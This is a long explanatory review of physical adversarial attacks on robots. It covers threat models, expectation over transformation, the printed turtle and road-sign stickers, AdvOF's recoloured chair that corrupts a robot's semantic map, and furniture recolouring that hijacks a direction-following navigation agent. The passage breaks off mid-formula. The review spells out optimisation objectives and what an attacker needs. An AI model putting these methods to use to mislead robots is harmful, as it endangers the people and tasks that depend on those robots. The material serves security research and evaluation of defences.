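# Attacks on robots through painted, 3D-printed and rearranged objects: what the attacker needs

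## What a threat model states and how a robot models its surroundings

In an attack through altered objects, someone changes or moves an object that a robot's cameras will later record, but leaves the robot's software, sensors and instructions alone. The attacker may paint the object, add a printed wrap or sticker, give it an odd shape, or just move a chair. The general term is environment manipulation. It interests security researchers because robots work in homes, shops and streets, where many people can touch the surroundings but very few have access to the software.

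The subject grew out of a finding about image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "chair" to a picture. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to a picture's pixels that make a classifier give the wrong label, while a person still recognises the picture. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. To attack a robot this way, an attacker has to put the change on a real surface, where it must still work despite the effects of printing, lighting and a camera whose movement the attacker does not control. An adversarial object has a surface or shape computed to cause a chosen error under those conditions.

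Published success rates for these attacks are hard to compare. A rate of 80% may come from an attacker who had a copy of the robot's program and an exact 3D model of the room, or from one who had neither. That rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can do and when they can do it.

### Five questions about the attacker

For altered objects, a threat model has to answer five questions:

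- What does the attacker want the robot to do?
- What can the attacker touch, and does anyone physically make the object?
- What data about the place does the attacker hold?
- How much does the attacker know about the robot's model?
- When does the change happen, relative to the robot's training, its mapping and its work?

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the current vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by when in the model's life the attack occurs. Using an altered object is usually what they call an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that its output serves the attacker.

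Attack goals are mainly divided into targeted, where the attacker wants one chosen wrong result, and untargeted, where any failure will do. The same object can have very different success rates on the two. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a computed sticker on a coffee mug and photographed it from 14 positions. The classifier labeled 71.4% of the photographs "cash machine", the chosen target, and none of them "mug".

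Physical access corresponds to the NIST capability of "testing data control", meaning that the attacker can alter what the deployed model receives. An attacker who paints an object has only partial control, because they choose how one surface looks but the robot's route determines the distance, the angle and how much of the image that surface fills. The degree of access also varies. An attacker may be able to replace an object, stick something on it, or only move it half a metre.

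NIST's knowledge heading covers what the attacker knows about the machine-learning system's training data, architecture and settings. A threat model for a robot should separately state what environmental data the attacker has, meaning images, depth readings, camera positions, 3D models or recordings of the place where the robot will work. An attacker could have a perfect copy of the robot's model without ever having seen the kitchen it will clean, and a visitor could record that kitchen with a phone but know nothing about the model.

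In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate how each change in the input affects the output. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this generous assumption is studied because it tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. Recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts to defeat a classifier, which is quick over an internet connection but very slow if each attempt means printing an object and waiting for a robot to drive past. The attacker can instead use transfer, which means designing the object on a substitute model and hoping that the robot's model makes the same mistake. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained values. Attacks on robot navigation have usually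 assumed white-box access. The table of representative attacks in *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) includes two that change the look of objects to misdirect a navigating agent, and both are white-box.

Altered-object attacks differ from poisoning in when they happen. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a robot's model learns from, so the model is faulty before the robot starts work. An altered object misleads a model that nobody has tampered with, while the robot is working. If the robot builds a map, it also matters when in its working life the attack happens, because of how it makes the map.

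### From camera images to a map

An environment modelling pipeline is the series of steps a robot uses to turn images into a 3D model or labelled map for planning. In *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI*, Raychaudhuri and Chang (2025) describe a common sequence for indoor robots, and most mapping robots in this field follow some version of it.

The robot starts with a colour image and a depth image, in which every pixel holds a distance. It also needs its camera's position and direction at that moment. Working robots estimate these by simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a family of methods that match landmarks across successive images and correct accumulated drift when the robot returns to a place. Much research in simulators skips this step and supplies the exact position, an assumption that Raychaudhuri and Chang call unrealistic for real robots.

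Depth and position together turn each pixel into a point in the room. For the pixel in column i and row j, at depth d, the calculation is

(X, Y, Z) = d · R⁻¹K⁻¹(i, j, 1) − t

where K describes the camera's lens and image centre, R its rotation and t its translation. Suppose that a camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and an image centre at column 320. A pixel at column 420, on the middle row, with a depth of 2.1 metres, then lies 2.1 × (420 − 320)/500 = 0.42 metres to the right of the camera's axis and 2.1 metres ahead. Repeating this for every pixel of every image produces a point cloud, a 3D scatter of coloured points in the shape of the room.

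So far, each point has a position and a colour, but no information about what object it belongs to. To add this, a neural network called a visual encoder converts regions of the colour image into features, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar things. Older systems used detectors with a fixed list of categories. Many newer ones use encoders such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, so the features of a picture of a sofa are close to those of the word "sofa".

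The robot then stores the features by location in a semantic map, whose cells record what is there, as labels or as features that software can match to words. In the common flat version, the software discards height and places everything in a grid seen from above. Raychaudhuri and Chang say that cells 20 to 30 centimetres on a side are good enough for homes and offices. With 25-centimetre cells, a chair half a metre square fills about four.

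Several images will contribute to the same cell, and maps combine them in different ways. Some keep only the latest reading, others take the maximum or the mean, and some use a small trained network. The rule matters to an attacker. If an altered chair yields wrong features in three views out of ten, a mean gives the error a weight of 30%, and the right features may well outweigh it. If the map keeps only the latest reading, the result depends on where the robot was when it last saw the chair. A maximum can preserve one strong wrong reading however many correct ones there are.

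When a person asks for "the sofa", the software converts the word into features, compares them with every cell and picks the region that matches best. A planner then computes a path to that region around whatever the map marks as an obstacle. The planner normally receives only the map, so it cannot detect a wrong label.

An altered object can affect this sequence at more than one point. A new surface pattern changes the colour image and therefore the features, the labels and the answer to the word query. The depth readings stay correct, so the map shows an object of the right size in the right place under the wrong name. *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) alters a chair in this way. A new shape also changes the depth image and the point cloud, and therefore the obstacles that the planner avoids. Moving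 an ordinary object produces no false readings if the robot looks again.

A robot often does not look again at what it has mapped. Some robots explore a building first and later perform their tasks from the finished map, which Raychaudhuri and Chang describe as a static snapshot that can stop matching the building. An attacker could place a computed pattern in front of such a robot during the mapping run and remove it afterwards, and the wrong label would remain in the map. A pattern put up after the run would not affect the map, but moving furniture then would make the map wrong.

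### A policy that keeps no map

Other robots work without a map. A vision-language-action model is a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write it as a policy π(a | o, l), the probability of each movement a given the images and joint readings so far, o, and the instruction, l. A visual encoder, often CLIP or a related model, converts the image into features. A language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into motor commands.

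In these models, the altered object can act only through the visual encoder, which Li and colleagues identify as the main interface for adversarial changes to images. The model then stores no label that an engineer could inspect and find wrong. The object's direct influence also lasts for less time, because once it leaves the camera's view it remains only in any recent images the policy still uses. But the arm may already have moved to the wrong place, and the next image comes from there. Some of these models also produce a series of movements from a single observation, so one misleading image can determine all of them.

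Builders of vision-language-action models usually take a public encoder and freeze it or adjust it only lightly, and many open-vocabulary maps also use public encoders. This is a weakness in both designs, because an attacker who knows nothing else about a robot can download something close to its first stage. Such an attack is gray-box in the NIST vocabulary, which is one reason to check whether an attack that a paper labels "black-box" really is.

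### Computing a surface that works from many sides

An attacker usually designs a surface pattern on a 3D model of the object. The model has a mesh, which is a shell of small flat polygons, and a texture, which is the image wrapped around that shell. The mesh may come from an online library, or software can rebuild it from photographs. Paint, a printed wrap or colour 3D printing can reproduce the texture on the real object.

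The attacker must then find out which change to the texture will move the robot's model towards the wrong answer. They can do this with differentiable rendering, which produces an image from a 3D model in a way that shows how each surface colour affects the result. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) used a simple form of it. For a fixed camera position and fixed lighting, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole picture is therefore Mx + b, where x is the texture, M holds the weights and b is the background. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how each picture pixel should change to raise the score of the wrong label, then use the weights in M to work out how to change the texture. The attacker changes the texture a little, renders again and repeats. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language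 Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (2024) applies the same principle to objects in simulated buildings.

A texture computed for one camera position tends to stop working when the camera moves. Expectation over transformation is the remedy that Athalye and colleagues introduced: optimise the pattern for its average effect over many viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. If g stands for one randomly drawn combination of these, and g(x) for the picture that results from texture x, the attacker looks for the altered texture x′ that maximises

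E( log P(y | g(x′)) − λ · distance(g(x′), g(x)) )

E is the average over the draws, and P(y | g(x′)) is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label y. The second term penalises visible change, measured as the difference between the pictures of the altered and original objects on a colour scale that approximates human perception. λ sets the penalty's weight.

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of the average. It has two patterns for a chair, four equally likely views, and a probability of the attacker's label for each pattern in each view. It omits the penalty.

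| | Front | Left | Right | Back | Average of log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.26 |
| Pattern B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

An attacker who tests only the front view will choose A, which looks almost perfect there. But A's average probability over all four views is 0.275, and it will probably fail against a robot that drives around the chair. B is not as convincing from any view as A is from the front, but it has the higher average, and the method selects it. The logarithm strengthens the preference for B because it penalises a view in which the pattern almost completely fails much more than it rewards a near-perfect one.

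Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger, more visible change to the texture, and they offer no guarantee for conditions outside the range. Environmental data helps an attacker narrow that range. An attacker who knows that the robot always enters by the same door can optimise for a small set of views, rather than all the views they would have to cover if they knew nothing about the place.

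### The printed turtle and the road signs, 2017–2018

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues showed that printed adversarial pictures could still cause errors when a phone photographed them almost straight on. Researchers disagreed about whether such attacks would work on a moving camera. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that they were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. Two experiments in the following months countered this argument, at least for classifiers.

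Athalye and colleagues designed a plastic turtle to be classified as a rifle, a target they picked at random. They had white-box access to the classifier, InceptionV3, which was standard at the time. They simulated every rotation of the object, lighting from half to double strength, camera noise, and errors in each colour channel to allow for an inaccurate 3D printer. The simulated backgrounds were plain colours. They then printed the turtle in colour and took 100 photographs while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. It classified an unaltered print correctly every time. It labelled a baseball designed to be classified as espresso as espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. In simulation, the average success rate across 200 combinations of object and target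 was 83.4%.

Making the turtle required complete knowledge of the model but no data about any particular place. The model's only task was to name the small object in photographs. The experiment involved no robot or map, but it showed that a physical object can be designed so that a model keeps misclassifying it through large changes of viewpoint.

Eykholt and colleagues altered a real stop sign of the kind found on roads. They confined the pattern to black and white stickers in shapes that resemble graffiti, and added a penalty for colours that a printer reproduces badly. They computed the pattern by averaging over synthetic variations and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, arguing that synthetic changes alone can miss physical effects. Their attacker therefore collected some data about the setting, but only about how signs look from a road. The attack was white-box,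 against a classifier that they had trained themselves on 17 common American signs.

In fixed positions from 5 to 40 feet away, the best stickers made the classifier label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in all the test images. For a drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car, approached the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The target label appeared in 84.8% of those frames. A second sticker design, laid out as the words "love" and "hate", produced the target label in only 66.67% of the fixed-position images. It failed in four of the five views from 5 feet but worked in every view from 15 feet or more. No car acted on any of these labels. The researchers had cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With a partly random crop, the best stickers' rate of producing the target label fell to an average of 70%.

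The cropping skips a step, because a vehicle has to use a detector to find a sign in the image before it can name it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues found that the stickered signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method succeeded against detectors.

Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model through reverse engineering. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, because commercial sign-recognition systems are closed and no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them exists. They therefore used public substitute models to design sign-hiding stickers, following the road-sign method and its successors, and tested the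 stickers on four car models on sale in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time on one type of sign with one particular car.

Wang and colleagues propose that a form of memory is part of the explanation. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it remembers the sign and its location until it has passed the spot. Stickers that hide a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to succeed only once. If there are ten such moments, independent of one another, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in about 35% of approaches, while a fake sign that works only 10% of the time at each succeeds in about 65%. When the researchers recalculated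 earlier results with this memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. A household robot's semantic map is a similar but longer-lasting memory. If its rule were to preserve strong readings, adding a false entry would again be easier than keeping a true one out. A map that averages its readings would give the attacker less of that advantage.

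## Altering a chair so that a robot's map labels it as something else

In May 2025 Xie and colleagues published Adversarial Object Fusion (AdvOF), an attack on robots that navigate with a semantic map. The attacker chooses one object in a building, such as a chair, and computes changes to its surface colours that make the robot's map label it as something else, such as a table. A robot sent to the chair may then stop in the wrong place or never find it. The researchers propose an attacker could make the altered object with paint or a 3D printer. They tested the attack only in simulated buildings, by editing the recorded images of each object.

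### The attacker, the paint and the printer

The attacker in this threat model can enter the place where the robot works, collect environmental data and modify objects. Xie and colleagues set no limit on how much data the attacker collects or how long the attacker stays. The attacker wants the robot to fail to reach the chosen object but still recognise everything around it. The alteration also has to work from viewpoints the attacker did not choose, because users give different instructions and the robot will approach from different sides.

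The attack targets the vision-language model that converts camera images into features for the map. The threat model includes a white-box version and a black-box version, in which the attacker designs the object using a substitute navigation program. Neither version targets the language model that picks landmarks out of a user's instruction or the software that drives the robot.

The researchers support their claim that an attacker could paint the object by citing Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), who in *Adversarial Camouflage* disguised computed patterns in natural-looking styles. They put the patterns on the target object or in the background behind it, and fooled image classifiers in both digital and physical tests. This is good evidence that a pattern on a real object can mislead a model without looking suspicious to people. It is weaker evidence for AdvOF, partly because the model attacked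 was a classifier with no map. Duan and colleagues also start from large changes and then hide them in a style, whereas AdvOF puts a fairly tight limit on how far any colour may change. A large pattern can tolerate more distortion from bad paint and poor light before it stops working.

The citation for 3D printing is *An Overview on 3D Printing Technology* (Shahrubudin, Lee and Ramlan, 2019), a general survey of printer types, their industrial uses and the materials they need. It supports the uncontroversial claim that people can print objects from a computer model, but doesn't address whether a printed object would fool a robot. The plastic turtle that Athalye and colleagues printed in 2017 would have been a better precedent.

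### Finding the chair and recolouring it

The attacker starts with colour and depth images of the building, the camera's lens data, and the camera's position for each image. Three existing models then locate the chair. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, selects the images that contain a chair. Grounding DINO, which detects objects from a written name, draws a box around the chair, and the segmentation model SAM marks its exact pixels.

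A building may have many chairs, and several images may show the same one from different sides. The software therefore converts the marked pixels into 3D points, using the same depth calculation as a mapping robot, and groups nearby points with a clustering method called DBSCAN. Two chairs a metre apart should form two clusters, even if one partly hides the other in some images. Xie and colleagues choose one cluster at random to attack. When they instead used the positions that SAM found in the flat images, the positions were disordered and did not match the object's real place in the room. Depth readings and camera positions are therefore important to the published method, and ordinary snapshots would not supply them directly.

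The attacker next changes the colour of each point in the cluster slightly, by at most 32/255 in the main tests. If that limit applies to each colour channel separately, as is usual, a brown point with red, green and blue values of 120, 80 and 50 could become as dark as 88, 48 and 18 or as light as 152, 112 and 82. A person would probably notice the difference on a plain chair, but would still see a chair. The researchers found that higher limits made the attack stronger, but judged 32 to be enough.

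Two penalties keep the altered chair close to the original: the squared difference between the old and new colours, and the Chamfer distance, which measures the difference in shape. To compute the Chamfer distance, the program takes the squared distance from each point of the altered chair to the nearest point of the original, does the same from the original to the altered chair, and adds up the results. The first half of the sum grows if a point sticks out of the old surface, and the second half grows if the altered chair has a gap. The shape penalty suggests that the program may move points as well as recolour them, although the researchers report no limit in centimetres.

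So far nothing pushes the chair towards "table". To do that, the software projects the altered points into each recorded view, runs the robot's encoder on the resulting image and compares features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For a targeted attack it minimises

L = −S(image) − 0.5 · S(word) − 0.01 · S

S(image) is the altered chair's similarity to a picture of a real table, and S(word) is its similarity to the word "table". The attacker needs both because the robot's map stores features from images but its user asks in words. For an untargeted attack, the software instead makes the chair less similar to its original appearance and to the word "chair", so the attacker doesn't need a picture of a table.

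S compares the rest of the image before and after the change. Recolouring a chair can affect the wall behind it because an encoder uses the surroundings when it computes the features of any one region. In early trials without S, the recoloured chair disturbed the robot's recognition of the background. S has a very small weight, however. A change that raises the similarity to "table" by 0.10 lowers L by 0.05. If the same change lowers background similarity by 0.10, that adds only 0.001 to L.

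### Giving some views more weight than others

Athalye and colleagues averaged over random viewpoints. AdvOF works with the views in the recording and gives more weight to those that show the object well. The weight of view v comes from

w = score + Nᵥ/N

where the score is the detector's confidence and Nᵥ is the number of pixels that the object fills in that view. The software then divides each w by the sum of all of them. A made-up chair with three recorded views, taking N as the object's total pixel count over all views, gives these weights:

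| View | Score | Pixels | Share of pixels | w | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close up | 0.90 | 30,000 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| From the side | 0.70 | 15,000 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| From the doorway | 0.40 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The close view counts three times as much as the view from the doorway. This weighting makes sense if the robot's map depends mostly on close, clear images. But the weights reflect the attacker's recording, and a robot that sees the chair only from the doorway will get the view that influenced the design least.

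The software works through the views one at a time, and a change that helps in one view can undo progress in the previous one, so it runs two checks. If the new change alters the pattern in the previous view too much, the software rejects it, lowers the current view's weight and tries again. If the pattern has stayed similar but L for the previous view has shifted by 0.05 or more, the software rejects the change and tries again with a tighter colour limit. After a set number of failures it skips the view, so a view the attacker recorded may contribute nothing to the finished object.

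### How the map cell changes its word

The robot looks for an object by comparing the features in each map cell with the features of words. Real features have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. "Chair" has the features (1, 0), "table" has (0, 1), and a cell containing the unaltered chair has (0.80, 0.60). The cell's similarity is 0.80 to "chair" and 0.60 to "table", so the robot labels it "chair". If recolouring the chair changes the cell's features to (0.28, 0.96), the similarities become 0.28 and 0.96, and the robot labels the cell "table".

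The map may combine several images of the chair, and the pattern may work in only some of them. Take a map that averages ten images:

| Images in which the pattern works | Average features | Best word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | (0.80, 0.60) | chair |
| 2 of 10 | (0.696, 0.672) | chair |
| 3 of 10 | (0.644, 0.708) | table |
| 10 of 10 | (0.28, 0.96) | table |

In this example, three altered images out of ten are enough to change the label, even though the other seven are correct, because the cell only just counted as a chair to begin with and the altered views are strongly table-like. Averaging protects an object much better when the encoder recognises it confidently than when it recognises it only weakly.

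The robots in these experiments drive to the map cell that scores highest for the word in the instruction, so changing a chair's label does not by itself determine where the robot goes. A robot sent to the chair may drive to a different chair, if there is one. A robot sent to the table will drive to the altered chair only if that chair scores higher than every real table in the map. Making a robot miss an object is therefore easier than luring it to one, and the main navigation measures in this work record only whether the robot reached the right object, not where it went instead.

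### Four navigation programs in scanned buildings

Xie and colleagues attacked four navigation programs, all of which use vision-language models to find objects that a user names:

- VLMaps combines image features with a 3D reconstruction in a spatial map, much like the pipeline in the example above.
- CoW (short for "CLIP on Wheels") adapts existing image-and-text models to search for a named object, without training for that particular task.
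- CLIP-Fields keeps its scene in a neural network that returns features for a given position, rather than in a grid.
- ORION searches for a particular person's belongings and can talk with the user while it does so.

The tests ran in Habitat, a simulator that shows a virtual robot realistic views of scanned buildings. The scans came from two collections, Matterport3D with 90 buildings and Habitat-Matterport 3D with 1,000. For each program and collection, the researchers chose 20 scenes at random, then 10 objects in each scene and 10 instructions for each object. The resulting 2,000 instructions involve only 200 altered objects, because all ten instructions for an object depend on the same pattern. Random choice strengthens the design, since an attacker free to choose would avoid objects that are hard to disguise.

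A trip counted as successful if the robot stopped within one metre of its target. A second measure gave less credit to trips with detours, so a robot that travelled 8 metres when 6 would have been enough scored 0.75 instead of 1. The researchers also measured how often the vision model gave the attacker's label. This rate can differ from the trip results. If the altered chair stands beside a real table, for example, a robot could mistake one for the other and still stop close enough to succeed.

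The example given for AdvOF is a single chair. Before the attack, the vision model's confidence that the object was a chair was 0.44. After the attack, its confidence that the same object was a table was 0.81. The first score is rather low, so this chair may have been one of the objects the model was unsure about, which are the easiest to relabel. An older attack called MF, which spreads faint noise over the whole image, only lowered the score for "chair" from 0.44 to 0.41. Another, AdvCLIP, lowered it to 0.13 with a patch computed separately for each view. That may well be enough to stop a robot finding the chair, but AdvCLIP's patches did not work on views they had not been computed for.

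The comparison also included two attacks designed for 3D objects, ST and TT3D. ST computes a pattern from the history of the robot's movements. It worked when the robot later took similar routes but did poorly when new instructions sent it elsewhere. TT3D, which builds its object with a neural 3D reconstruction, did better than ST but also disturbed the recognition of nearby things. AdvOF had the strongest effect on trips to altered objects and did little harm to trips to other objects, whereas MF's noise made the robots worse at both. AdvOF's advantage over the four older attacks is unsurprising, since only AdvOF was built for navigation programs of this type.

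A harder test had the vision models label 20 images of each altered object, taken from positions the attacker had not recorded. MF and AdvCLIP failed, ST and TT3D worked inconsistently, and AdvOF kept much of its effect. AdvOF also worked on an example object from a distant view through to a close one. These results are probably the best evidence that AdvOF finds a pattern belonging to the object and does not merely exploit a few known pictures. But they concern single images, and a robot that makes its own new recording of the room also has to combine its images into a map.

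Many instructions name several objects in order, such as a chair, then a sofa, then a sink. Altering the first object did the most damage. A robot that goes to the wrong first object often ends up in a part of the building that doesn't contain the others, so it fails at those too. When the altered object came last, the robot had already completed the rest. An attacker who can repaint only one object would therefore benefit from knowing the usual order of the robot's errands, a kind of environmental data that the threat model does not include.

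### Transfer to other encoders, images and robots

An attacker who does not know the robot's model depends on transfer, and Xie and colleagues tested three kinds.

They first changed the size or design of the image encoder and kept the general type of model. For CLIP, they moved patterns between a smaller and a larger version. For LSeg, a related model that assigns features to individual pixels, they moved them between two different encoder designs. The attack's performance fell by at most 25.0%. If that is a relative figure, an attack that works 80% of the time would drop to 60%. An attacker with gray-box access, who knows that a robot uses some version of CLIP but not which one, would therefore lose fairly little by guessing wrong.

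For the second kind, they tested the patterns on different sets of scenes, and the largest fall was only 7.9%. The sets contained the same altered objects, and the researchers explain that for a given object, a different set amounts to a different collection of views. The result therefore applies to new camera positions, and does not show whether a chair prepared using pictures of one room would work in a room the attacker has never seen.

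The remaining test, which is the closest to a real black-box attack, moved patterns between navigation programs with different vision-language models. The effect fell significantly, to about the strength of the older attacks with white-box access, which had been weak or erratic on these programs. The main result, in which the robot reliably labels a chair as a table, therefore assumes the attacker has a copy of the robot's model. That assumption is less extreme than it would be for a commercial car, because these programs use public encoders.

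### A painted chair and an edited recording

In the experiments, the researchers computed a pattern, replaced the recorded colour and depth data for the chosen object with altered data, rebuilt the map and had the robot carry out its tasks. They did not paint or print anything, so they did not test whether an attacker could produce the same altered data by changing a real chair.

Someone who alters a recording needs access to the robot's files or to the link from its camera. That is an attack on the robot's data, and a threat model should keep it separate from environment manipulation. Other researchers explicitly study data attacks that no one could carry out by painting an object. In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) led a robot along a route of the attacker's choice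 by changing a few images too slightly for people to notice. In *AdvNav* (2026), researchers added patterns to the robot's first-person view throughout its journey and improved them by watching how the robot behaved, without access to the model's internals.

Xie and colleagues use the edited recording as a stand-in for a painted chair. It is realistic in one respect, which is that its images are consistent with one another, because AdvOF computes a single pattern on the 3D points and projects it into every view. AdvCLIP's separate patches lack this consistency, since no single chair could display a different patch to every camera position.

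The stand-in is less realistic about the surface. AdvOF produces colours for a cloud of separate points, while a printer needs a continuous surface and a painter needs a pattern with some minimum size of detail. Converting the points into either form could lose fine detail. The cloud also has no points where the recording did not reach, such as the underside of the seat or a back that stood against the wall. If the robot later sees those parts, it will see the ordinary chair. An edited image also contains exactly the colours the software chose, while real paint dries to a slightly different shade, shines under a lamp and falls partly into shadow.

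To check robustness, the researchers digitally distorted images of the altered objects. They sheared the images by up to 16 degrees, shrank them to 80%, added random noise, and changed the brightness to half or one and a half times the original. AdvOF remained fairly effective, though shearing and noise weakened it more than changes in brightness did. The noise test was fairly demanding if the setting of 0.1 means a tenth of the colour range, because the typical disturbance would then be about 25 levels, not far below the 32 that the attack itself is allowed to use.

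Even so, the pattern can survive these distortions more easily than the conditions in a real room. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel and from image to image, so much of it cancels out when an encoder processes a whole region or a map averages several views. An error in the paint is the same in every image, so it does not cancel out. Halving the brightness of an image turns neighbouring values of 100 and 120 into 50 and 60, which preserves the pattern's relative contrast, but a lamp on one side of a chair brightens some parts and leaves others dark. AdvOF's calculation also does not account for printing errors, although the calculations for the turtle and the road signs did.

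A direct test would be to paint the chair, have a robot record the room again with its own camera, and check what the new map contains. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar test on maps for driving. The researchers first computed changes to road images that made a mapping system miss road boundaries or add false ones. They then copied the main shapes by hand in pavement chalk on a closed road and drove the same set of cameras past. The crude chalk copy lacked the computed pattern's fine texture, but it still shifted the system's detections in the predicted direction. This was one small demonstration on roads rather than furniture, and its patterns came from a program that looks for plausible changes to a scene. AdvOF's small colour changes might survive hand copying much less well. Indoors, *Not What You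 Asked For* (2026) reports that a printed word stuck on an object put false entries into a household robot's map under physical conditions, but that attack needs no computed pattern.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, object to testing navigation robots with unusual textures because the robots rarely encounter them in practice. They vary the indoor lighting instead. This is a fair criticism of using such textures to measure everyday reliability, but it applies less to deliberate attacks. An attacker can put a strange chair in a room precisely because the robot has never seen one. AdvOF's tests included no human observers, so they don't show whether people in the room would leave the chair there.

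### The recording the attacker would need

Xie and colleagues describe one set of recorded views for each scene. The software searches these views for the chair, optimises the pattern on them, puts the altered data back and rebuilds the map. They don't describe a separate recording by the attacker. In the navigation tests, the attacker in effect knew the images the robot would use to make its map, including the camera positions.

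A real attacker would have a harder task. They would have to visit the building with a depth camera, or estimate depth from ordinary pictures, and then leave to compute the pattern. They would return with the painted chair or paint it on the spot, and the robot would have to map the room after that, because paint doesn't change a stored map. The robot's path and camera height would also differ from the attacker's. A person filming at eye level sees the top of a seat, while a low robot may see mostly legs and the underside. The test with 20 new images per object suggests that the attack still works after a moderate change of viewpoint, but the researchers do not report how the result varied with the distance between the new and old camera positions.

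The researchers also did not measure how little data the attack needs. They varied the colour limit, where the altered object appeared in the instruction and the parts of the method, but not the number of recorded views or the accuracy of the depth and position data. AdvOF may need a full scan of the building, or it may work nearly as well with a dozen images of the chair taken from a few sides. A delivery worker could take a dozen pictures in a minute, but a full scan would require a long and conspicuous visit or a copy of the robot's own recordings.

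## Repainting furniture to redirect a robot that follows written directions

Some robots follow written directions such as "leave the office, turn left and wait by the sofa", choosing each move from what they can see instead of looking up their destination on a map. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues recoloured one piece of furniture in a scanned building so that a program of this type would either stop beside it or take a route the attacker had chosen. The attack targets the robot's movements, so the program doesn't have to mistake the furniture for any particular object. They tested the attack only in simulation.

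### Following directions through a scanned building

The directions come mainly from Room-to-Room (R2R), a collection introduced in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017). It was built from the Matterport3D scans that Xie and colleagues also used. Over 400 online workers looked at routes in a 3D viewer and wrote directions that "a smart robot" could follow. The collection has 7,189 routes, which average 10 metres, and three sets of directions for each route, which average 29 words per set.

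The program moves through the building by jumping between fixed viewpoints roughly 2.25 metres apart. Each building has about 117 of them on average. At each viewpoint, the program receives a panorama and either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. A trip succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* that such idealised movement does not reflect the difficulties of physical robots. This movement also makes the attack easier, because the camera will be in exactly the positions for which the attacker computed the colours, whereas a real robot might pass half a metre to one side.

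Yang and colleagues attacked HAMT, a widely used navigation program from 2021. HAMT combines the directions, the current panorama and a record of earlier images and moves, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and takes the most probable one. The recoloured furniture changes the features that HAMT computes from the panorama. HAMT adds those features to its record, so a recoloured sofa can still influence a decision after it has left the camera's view.

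### What the attacker has and does not have

The attacker in this threat model can change the colours of one object, and has:

- a full 3D scan of the building, including its surface colours
- HAMT's structure and trained weights, which makes the attack white-box
- at least five examples of directions whose routes pass the furniture

The scan is the hardest item to obtain. *Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes how the scans used here were made. An operator places a tripod with three colour and three depth cameras at points about 2.5 metres apart, across the whole walkable floor. At each point the cameras turn to six directions and take 18 colour images with matching depth. The operator marks windows and mirrors in an app, and software then works out the camera positions and combines the images into one textured mesh. An average building in the collection has 517 square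 metres of floor and 120 panoramas, made from 2,160 colour images. Copying a scan that the owner had already commissioned would be easier than making one.

The examples are much easier to get. Each is a set of directions and its route, and since R2R has three sets per route, five examples may cover only two routes. The *Supplementary Material of Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* reports using about six examples per case to compute the colours and two more to choose the best version. A real attacker who knew roughly where the robot went could write the directions at home.

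The attacker doesn't know which directions the robot will receive or how it will reach the furniture. One user may send it past a sofa to the kitchen, and another may send it past the same sofa to a bedroom. HAMT uses the directions and its earlier images to choose each move, so colours that work only with "go to the kitchen" would be of little use. The software therefore searches for colours that work on average over the examples, as Athalye and colleagues did over viewpoints for their turtle.

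### Raising the probability of a whole route

The position from which the attack starts is called the attack viewpoint. From there, the attacker chooses a route v̂₀, v̂₁ and so on, ending with the command to stop. For each example, the software calculates

L = −Σ ln π(v̂ₜ | I, route so far, images so far)

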